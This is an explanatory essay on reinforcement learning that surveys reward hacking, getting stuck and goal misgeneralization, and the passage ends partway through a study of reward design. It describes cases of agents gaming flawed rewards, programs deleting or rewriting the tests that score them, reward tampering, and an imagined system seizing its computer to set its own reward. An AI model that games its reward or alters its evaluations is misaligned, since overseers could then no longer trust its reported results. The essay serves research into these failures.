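# Reward hacking and getting stuck: why reinforcement learning agents miss the intended objective, and whether curiosity helps

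## What a reinforcement learning agent is trained to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error in a changing environment (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, *Reinforcement Learning*). The programmer supplies a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward. Unlike in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, the agent is not shown the correct action. This has worked very well in games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) follows the field from a network that learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Developers now use the same family of methods to train language models.

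In a game like Go, the objective is to win, and a reward for winning captures it. In most tasks, the reward is only a proxy for what the designers want done (the intended objective). An agent can collect plenty of reward without doing what the designers wanted, miss most of the available reward, or do everything right in training and then pursue something else in a new environment. A small maze can illustrate all of these failures and the learning process behind them.

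### The learning loop

A simple example of a reinforcement learning task is a maze on a grid, with the start in the bottom left corner and an exit in the top right. At each step the agent observes the state, which here is the square it stands on, and takes one of four actions: up, down, left or right. The environment moves the agent, or leaves it in place if there is a wall, and returns the resulting state and a reward. The reward is 1 for stepping onto the exit and 0 for every other move. An episode is one run from the start until the agent reaches the exit or a step limit. The agent then goes back to the start and tries again, often many thousands of times.

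An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each action. Learning changes these probabilities by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters.

Often the agent sees less than the full state. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many places, each requiring a different move, so the agent needs some memory of what it has already seen.

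### Return and discounting

Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. From step t onwards it is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's worked case has γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal. An agent that gets there in 15 steps earns 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps earns about 0.84. Nobody has told the agent to hurry, but the shorter route now pays slightly more.

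With a discount factor of γ = 0, the agent values only the next reward, so in the maze only the last move before the exit has any value. With γ = 1, every route that ends at the exit has a return of 1, whatever its length, so the agent has no reason to prefer a direct one. One interpretation of the discount factor is that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. Murphy treats γ as a choice for the designer, like the reward, and both shape the agent's behaviour.

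### How a policy improves

Suppose the agent comes to a fork. The left branch leads to the exit and a return of 0.9. The right branch leads to a dead end, and by the time the agent has turned round and found the exit, its return is only 0.5. At the beginning of training, the agent takes each branch half the time, so its expected return at the fork is 0.7. Going left brings 0.2 more than expected, and going right brings 0.2 less. Researchers call this difference the advantage of the action. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. As the agent goes left more often, the expected return at the fork rises towards 0.9, the advantage of going left shrinks towards zero, and the policy stabilizes.

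Methods that adjust the policy directly in this way are policy-gradient methods. Leaving out some discounting, the update is

θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more probable. A is the advantage, which decides whether to move in that direction or away from it, and η sets the size of the step. In practice the algorithm has to estimate the advantage from a limited number of episodes, and the estimates are noisy. Many methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to predict the expected return. (Another family, which includes Q-learning, learns the value of each action first and then picks the action with the highest value.)

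This update uses the actions the agent took and the reward that followed. It includes no information about exits or what the designer intended, and it cannot credit an action the agent has never tried.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard policy-gradient method, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy, and the algorithm updates the policy in several passes over that batch. With the plain update, repeated passes often change the policy so much that they wreck it. PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one and, with the usual setting of 0.2, removes any gain from pushing that ratio above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. With this clipping, PPO averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random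 policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with no clipping or other penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because it failed very badly on one task. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular algorithms of its kind, and work on language models still builds on the idea. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from PPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. That limit makes learning steadier but does not affect whether the reward is a good one.

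### Exploration

Suppose the agent has found a 30-step route to the exit, with a return of about 0.74. A side passage it has never entered might be a dead end, or it might lead to a 12-step route worth about 0.89. Taking the known route is exploitation, and trying the passage is exploration. The agent must choose between them without knowing where the passage leads, which is called the exploration–exploitation trade-off. If it only exploits, it keeps the first route it found, and if it never stops exploring, it does not benefit from what it has learned.

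The simplest way to make an agent explore is to have it act at random occasionally. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks any action at random. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the higher-rated action 95% of the time, because half of its random picks also select that action. The rule is crude because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. In Murphy's comparison of exploration rules, the figure is 95% whether the agent rates the two actions at 9 and 1 or at 5.1 and 4.9. Designers often start with a large ε and reduce it during training.

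A bigger problem is that the random moves come one at a time. Suppose the side passage is five squares long and, at every square, the action the agent rates highest is to turn back. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes each step further in with probability 0.025, so it takes five in a row about once in a hundred million attempts. Murphy calls this "dithering", and one simple fix is to have the agent repeat a random action for several steps before it chooses again.

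Policy-gradient methods already choose actions at random, using the probabilities the policy outputs. But one action can become almost certain too early in training, so that the rest are hardly ever tried. The usual way to prevent this is an entropy bonus, a term added to the training objective that favors varied choices. Entropy is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. For two actions, it is about 0.69 when the choice is even, about 0.20 when the split is 95 to 5, and zero when the choice is certain. Schulman and colleagues offer the bonus as an optional part of PPO to ensure enough exploration, though they left it out of the robot comparison above.

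Neither device keeps a record of where the agent has been. An agent that moves back and forth at random in the first corridor has maximal entropy but has explored almost nothing. Intrinsic rewards are meant to address this. The agent generates them for itself, for example when it reaches a square it has rarely visited.

A pure RL agent learns from reward alone, with no demonstrations, no prior knowledge and no drive to explore beyond defaults like the two just described. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compares this to playing a board game that nobody has explained to you, losing over and over, and barely managing a win after weeks of play and thousands of games. A person would ask what the goal was. A language model is not a pure RL agent, because it learns a great deal from text before it receives any reward.

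### Three questions about one maze

When the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, the reward more or less measures what the designer wants. But suppose the designer worries that the exit is too far away and adds a reward of 0.1 for every step onto a marked square halfway there. The agent can step off the square and back on again. With γ = 0.99, collecting 0.1 on every second step adds up to about 5 if the episode never ends, and about 3.2 if it ends after 100 steps. The exit pays at most 1 and ends the episode. The policy with the highest return therefore walks to the marked square and keeps stepping on and off it. The reward is now a proxy reward that no longer matches the intended objective, and an agent that earns a high return this way is reward hacking. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, and a designer who watches only the return will think the agent has succeeded.

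Some researchers hold that a suitable reward always exists in principle. According to the "reward hypothesis", which Murphy discusses, everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Murphy thinks the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by those terms. Even if it is true, it doesn't help anyone write the reward down, and additions like the marked square look harmless when one makes them.

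Removing the marked square makes the reward correct again, but the agent may still not find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Murphy stresses that a correct reward can be hard to optimise, especially when it is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. If the exit is far enough away, an agent that starts with random moves may never reach it. Every episode then returns zero and the critic soon predicts zero, so no action has an advantage and the policy has nothing to learn from. Another agent may find the 30-step route, come to prefer it, and stop entering the passage that leads to the 12-step route. Policy-gradient methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves. Both agents are stuck, meaning that they have settled on behaviour that earns less reward than other behaviour they could have found. An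 agent that never reaches the exit is easy to spot because its return stays at zero, but the 30-step agent is harder to spot because its designer may not know that a better route exists.

An agent trained with a correct reward may still pursue the wrong goal when the designer puts it into a new maze. Suppose it learned the short route perfectly in mazes where the exit was always in the top right corner. Going to the exit and going to the top right corner required the same moves and earned the same reward, so training could not favour one goal over the other. If the new maze has its exit at the bottom, the agent may navigate skilfully to an empty corner. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this goal misgeneralization and distinguishes it from ordinary failure in unfamiliar surroundings, where an agent loses its ability to navigate and bumps into walls. Here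 the agent keeps that ability but uses it for the wrong goal. The designer cannot detect this from the training record, because both the return and the behaviour were correct during training.

Real systems can fail in more than one of these ways at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal badly and the agent can then generalize it badly. The paper also says that reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the reward signal itself, can be classed as goal misgeneralization. It seems simpler to count it as reward hacking, since an agent that rewrites its own score earns high reward without doing the task.

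Distinguishing these failures matters because they need different fixes. Removing the marked square stops the hopping but doesn't help the agent in the empty corner, whose reward was already correct. That agent needed training mazes with the exit in different places. More exploration might help the agent that never reached the exit. It would not stop the hopping, because the marked square would still earn more reward than leaving, and it could well lead an agent to that square sooner.

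## How agents exploit a reward

The marked square in the maze was an invented example, but researchers have recorded many real ones. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a collection of about 60. The paper uses "specification gaming" to mean both reward hacking and its equivalent in systems developed by other methods. Krakovna's post introducing the collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits it to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. The collection shows what can happen but not how often, because nobody has counted the agents that behaved as intended.

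An agent may exploit a reward that it can collect repeatedly, a measure that it can satisfy without doing the task, a fault in the simulator or game, or the mechanism that produces the reward.

### Rewards that the agent can collect repeatedly

A well-known case is a boat in the video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race and used the game in an internal racing-game benchmark.

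The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race. Yet its score, the only measure of success it had, was on average 20% higher than that of human players. Clark and Amodei add that completing the course in the normal way could not have earned as much.

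Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards the real objective. In the original account, however, OpenAI added no extra reward and used the game's own score. That score works well enough for human players, who want to win the race anyway, but it was a bad proxy for winning once it became the agent's only objective.

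In an older case, the designers did add the reward themselves. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The bicycle was a computer simulation (Randløv, 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*). The agent observed how far the bicycle was leaning and how far the handlebars had turned, and at each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. When the only signal was a punishment for falling, the agent fell about 500 times on average before it learned to balance.

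To teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, the researchers first tried rewarding it for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. On each lap it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away. Circling at the right radius is also a very stable way to ride a bicycle, so the agent was unlikely to fall off and stop earning reward.

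Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. A potential-based reward equals the change in some function of the state, such as closeness to the goal. Ignoring discounting, an agent then loses as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gains by moving back, so going in a full circle gains it nothing.

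A loop can also include an apparent loss, such as losing a life. *Back to Basics* (2018) trained agents on Atari games with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to a policy's parameters and combines the ones that score best. One agent playing Q\*bert, a game about jumping between platforms, collected a few points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it kept repeating the jump.

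### How large a prize for finishing has to be

An obvious repair for the boat is to add a prize for finishing. Whether that works depends on the size of the prize and on the discount factor γ. Suppose a loop pays 1 point every 10 steps forever. The finish is 100 steps away, pays B points once and ends the episode. The return from the loop is

γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

With γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 9.46. The prize for finishing is worth γ¹⁰⁰B at the start, or about 0.366B. Finishing is the better policy only if B is more than 9.46 / 0.366, or about 26. If a designer decides that finishing is worth ten targets and sets B to 10, the agent circles.

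With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 99.5 and the prize about 0.905B, so B has to exceed about 110. With γ = 0.9999, the threshold is about 1,010, and with no discounting, no finite prize is large enough. More far-sighted agents need a larger prize because they give more weight to future laps. Making the agent very short-sighted also raises the threshold, to about 252 at γ = 0.95, because the agent then barely values a finish that is 100 steps away. The usual setting of γ = 0.99 gives close to the lowest threshold for this loop.

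With a time limit, an agent can still spend most of the episode circling before it finishes. Suppose the episode ends after 1,000 steps, γ is 0.999, the prize is 50, and the finish is always 100 steps from the loop. An agent that can observe the time does best by circling for about 900 steps and then going to the finish. A designer who checked only whether the boat finished would miss the circling.

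### Measures that the agent can satisfy without doing the task

The boat at least had to keep hitting targets, which was part of the game. In other cases, the agent produces the right measurement without doing what the measurement was supposed to track.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. When they rewarded only a completed stack, the arm made no progress, so they added smaller rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, since that should only be possible if the arm is holding it. But in one version the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent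 collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over without grasping it.

Krakovna and colleagues, who made this case famous, explain that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, so the agent could raise that face by flipping the brick over. A full description of a stacked brick would also require its top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are easy to forget because people take them for granted when they stack bricks. Popov and colleagues reported the flip as one of several failures while they were designing the reward, though the retelling makes it sound like the result of the whole experiment. Their final policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

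Another of their agents grasped the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. This resembles the boat's loop, but the reward for a stacked brick was four times the reward for a held one. The agent would have received more reward by stacking the brick, so I would count this as getting stuck.

Even a sum of two sensible rewards can be exploited. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, first gives a wheeled robot one reward for driving forward and adds another for facing the commanded direction. Because the rewards are added, the robot can earn the first while driving the wrong way. The tutorial then multiplies the two terms so that the robot needs both. But the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a robot that faces directly away from the commanded direction and drives in reverse also earns reward. Whether this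 is a bug depends on what the designer wanted.

Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a system that OpenAI and DeepMind had built to learn from such feedback. A person watches two short video clips of the agent and picks the better one. The system fits a reward function to these choices, trains the agent on it, and selects more clips for comparison where its reward estimate is least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

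In a grasping task that OpenAI trained with human feedback, the robot moved its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators were judging a flat image, where this was hard to distinguish from a real grasp. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. Human feedback had removed the need to define a grasp in code, but the reward was still a proxy because it depended on whether the robot appeared to grasp the object on screen.

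Researchers who evolve programs instead of training them by reinforcement learning have met the same problem for decades. An evolutionary algorithm usually gives each candidate one score for a whole trial, and the candidates with the best scores produce the next generation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases from researchers in the field. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Sims had to let each creature settle before the measurement started.

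The cases in this collection also show that fixing one loophole can create another. The researcher Krcah scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, hoping they would jump. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold without jumping. They had evolved a long pole with a heavy head, and they kicked the foot of the pole into the air and toppled head first.

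### Faults in a simulator or game

A reward that would work well in the real world may still fail in a simulator. Simulators imitate the world imperfectly, and an agent may get its highest scores by exploiting their errors.

When Sims moved on to swimming, the simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and errors built up when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which exploited these errors to give them extra energy and let them swim at impossible speeds. In 1997, a researcher named Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. The controller was supposed to brake gently, and the algorithm produced near-perfect scores almost at once. The controllers were applying so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the program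 scored as no stress on the plane or the pilot. Feldt checked the evolutionary algorithm for errors before suspecting the simulator.

Reinforcement learning agents also find unintended ways to earn reward. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), two teams of agents play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, recounts that the hiders in early versions learned to run away forever. They didn't need a bug to do this because the space had no boundary. The researchers added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside a square 18 metres wide. The hiders then learned to build forts, and the seekers eventually found a bug in the simulated physics that let them ride on top of boxes into the forts.

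The other notable Q\*bert agent in *Back to Basics* found a bug in the game. It completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in a way that looked random. For a reason the researchers could not identify, the game did not move on to the next level. Instead, the platforms started to blink and the agent gained close to a million points. It did this in only 8 of 30 test games, so most of its scores were low even though they averaged about 263,000. The two other policies trained with the same method averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

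A simulated creature that swims by exploiting calculation errors would get nowhere in real water, but Krakovna and colleagues think the underlying problem also occurs outside simulators. In their view, the problem is a false assumption that the designer never thought to state, and designers make such assumptions about the real world too. Their example is a system for directing traffic whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. I find this convincing for agents that act on computers, where the "simulator" and the real environment are both software. I find it less convincing for a robot arm, which can't exploit bugs in real physics.

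### Tampering with the reward

An agent can also interfere with whatever calculates its reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any reward has a physical form, such as a number on a computer or a preference in someone's head, and an agent acting in the world may be able to tamper with it. Most designers assume that this is impossible, and they are usually right when the agent is inside a closed simulation.

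Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment with GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software by changing the code and keeping the versions that do best on a set of tests. The tests compared each version's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many versions suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and with nothing to compare against, the tests gave full marks to that version and all the others.

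In another GenProg experiment, the tests checked that the numbers in a program's output were in order, and the winning repair made the program return an empty list. The repair passed without tampering with the tests, because an empty list contains no numbers out of order. Fixing this required better tests, whereas fixing the problem of the deleted files required preventing the program from touching the tests at all.

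Douglas Lenat built Eurisko in the early 1980s as a program to discover useful rules of thumb. One of its rules reached the highest possible rating by assigning itself credit for what other rules had achieved. To prevent this, the programmers moved part of the code to a protected section that the rules could not modify.

Protecting the reward is harder when it depends on people. Krakovna and colleagues imagine the traffic system again, now rewarded for satisfying its users. It could give good directions or nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both would earn high reward, and the line between them is not obvious. Their most extreme example is an advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. Both examples were hypothetical in 2020. Evaluators have since found language models that rewrite the tests meant to score them.

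### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Finding the lagoon or the overflow takes some skill, so we would expect better agents to exploit flawed rewards more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with agents that controlled traffic, set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and played the Atari game Riverraid. For these settings they wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, each paired with a "true" reward that the agent never received. They trained policies on the proxies, varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured both rewards.

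In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward, and in four of those the change was sudden. The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a side road. The true reward favoured short journeys, and the proxy replaced this with high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car they controlled on the side road and left it there, so it never finished its journey. Suppose ten cars on the highway drive at 30 metres per second, and all eleven would drive at 25 if the last one merged. Keeping that car stopped raises the average speed from 25 to about 27.3.

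The result depends partly on what counts as the true reward. For the diabetic patient, the larger networks reduced the medical risk, which the proxy measured. They counted as worse because the extra insulin they used cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance might prefer them. The epidemic agent did well on health and the economy, but it imposed restrictions before the public could see a reason for them, and the proxy left out the political consequences. I think the three traffic cases are stronger evidence than these two.

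Nor did capability always hurt. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. (Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, which is an excellent way not to shoot anyone.)

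Pan and colleagues found that the harmful proxies were positively correlated with the true reward in most cases, even for policies that had learned to exploit the proxy. The harm therefore usually can't be explained by a proxy that had little relation to the true reward. A proxy can correlate with the true reward across a sample of behaviour and still be exploited, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest on the proxy, however rare that behaviour was in the sample.

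A model in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes this more precise. It treats the reward for an output as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the true quality, s is a spurious feature that happened to earn approval, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on quality. Training multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r/λ), and a smaller λ means stronger optimization.

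In an invented example, half of an untrained system's answers are good and earn a reward of 0.6. Another 49% are bad and earn 0. The last 1% are also bad but have the spurious feature, and earn 0.8. The correlation between reward and quality is about 0.97, so the reward would look accurate in a test on these answers. Training with λ = 0.1 raises the share of good answers from 50% to 87%. With λ = 0.05 the share is 48%, and with λ = 0.02 it is 0.2%, because nearly every answer now has the spurious feature. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in another version of Riverraid, where longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

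The drop can come suddenly, so extrapolating from smaller agents may give no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that a person had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where chance would give 50%. One detector reached 88.9% on a traffic bottleneck but only 45.2% on the epidemic. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

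## When a reward can be exploited, and why designers risk it

Pan and colleagues looked for bad policies after training had produced them. It would be more useful to know before training whether a reward is safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) states this question precisely in terms of two rewards, the proxy and a "true" reward that correctly measures the intended objective.

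Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no pair of policies does this, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable, so an agent that increases its proxy return never reduces its true return, although it may not increase it either.

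Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. As long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, omitting the kitchen is harmless, because any gain on the proxy is at least as large as the loss from a dirty kitchen. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

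Whether a proxy that treats unequal rooms as equal is hackable also depends on the rooms' true values. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because it rewards the attic and bedroom together twice as much as the kitchen even though they are worth only 2.5.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

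Even the harmless omission of the kitchen from the proxy reward becomes a problem once the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing has an expected return of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy return but halves the true return.

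Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every pair of rewards is hackable. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best on both and another is worst on both. We can rescale each return so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose a third policy then gets 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start of each episode, following the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, has an expected return of 0.5 on both rewards. Switching from the coin toss to the third policy raises the proxy return to 0.6 and lowers the true return to 0.4, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable.

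A proxy reward is unhackable in only two cases. Either every policy gets the same return on the proxy and the true reward after rescaling, so the two rewards differ only in their units, or one of the rewards is the same whatever the agent does. For any other pair, choosing between policies at random, with suitable probabilities, makes it possible to raise the proxy return while lowering the true return.

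An agent that chooses its action from the current state alone can't remember a coin toss, so this case needs another argument. The return of a policy is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a)

where F(s,a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. Changing the action probabilities slightly changes these counts slightly. Unless the two returns increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the gradients of the two returns to extend this picture to agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment.

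Skalse and colleagues showed that the result still holds for only the policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy return, however small that distance, and for only the policies that are almost deterministic. It fails for finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight yes-or-no cleaning plans. For those, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added. This guarantee does not cover a neural network whose action probabilities can vary continuously.

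The theorem proves only that some change of policy would raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. It applies equally to the CoastRunners score and to a driving reward whose only flaw is that it ignores slight tyre wear. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behaviour with low proxy return and high true return as evidence of hackability. Skalse and colleagues say this is rarely a concern, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice.

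One way to relax the definition is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two, the policy that scores best on the proxy and a reference policy. The test is then whether optimising the proxy leaves the designer worse off than a known alternative.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The definition is meant to exclude rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. An agent that maximises that reward will behave terribly, but it isn't exploiting a plausible measure. The reference policy is also meant to provide a threshold below which a result counts as hacking, since a mediocre policy is not necessarily exploitative.

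Under their definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the highway task from Pan and colleagues, the reference policy is a standard model of human driving. When humans drive, high average speed is associated with short journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. But human drivers almost never stop permanently on a side road, so the correlation can't be used to predict what happens when a car does.

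Whether a behavior counts as reward hacking under this definition depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy never finishes a race, a boat that circles forever is no worse at finishing, so it would not be hacking.

The definition leads to a remedy, which is to reward the agent on the proxy but penalise it for straying from what the reference policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise

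J_proxy(π) − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions differ from those of the reference policy. If μ is the share of time the agent spends on each state and action, and μ_ref is the reference policy's share, then χ² is the sum of μ²/μ_ref, minus 1. They proved that if this quantity is higher than it is for the reference policy itself, the true return has risen too.

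Suppose the car is parked on the side road 0.1% of the time under the reference policy and 10% of the time under the new one. If all other states are grouped into one, χ² is about 9.8. With a correlation of 0.8, the penalty is about 1.9 standard deviations of the proxy reward, and parking has to raise the average proxy reward by more than that for the theorem to guarantee an improvement. If the reference policy never parks, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

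Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with a simpler penalty on the agent's choice of action in each state. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
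| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, agents trained on the proxy reward hacked it in all four tasks. Penalising agents for visiting different states from the reference policy led to better results than that policy in every task, but penalising them for taking different actions did not help in the epidemic or insulin tasks. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at every step has hardly changed its actions, but the differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

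These results are encouraging, but they use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which a designer without access to the true reward could not pick as reliably. In the epidemic task, the penalty also recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved, because it kept the agent close to a mediocre reference.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent to do well on the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method in the environments they tested. But a correlation measured under the reference policy doesn't constrain the reward in states that policy never visits, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad.

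### Sparse and dense rewards

Designers could avoid these problems by rewarding only the true measure of success. In a passage quoted in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), Sutton and Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, not how. But the true measure is often sparse, and an agent that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for progress, good posture, low speed or anything else that seems to lead to success. These dense rewards give the agent feedback at almost every step, but also more ways to earn reward without succeeding.

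In practice, designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. To test how well this method works, they gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent should stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose the learning algorithm and set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

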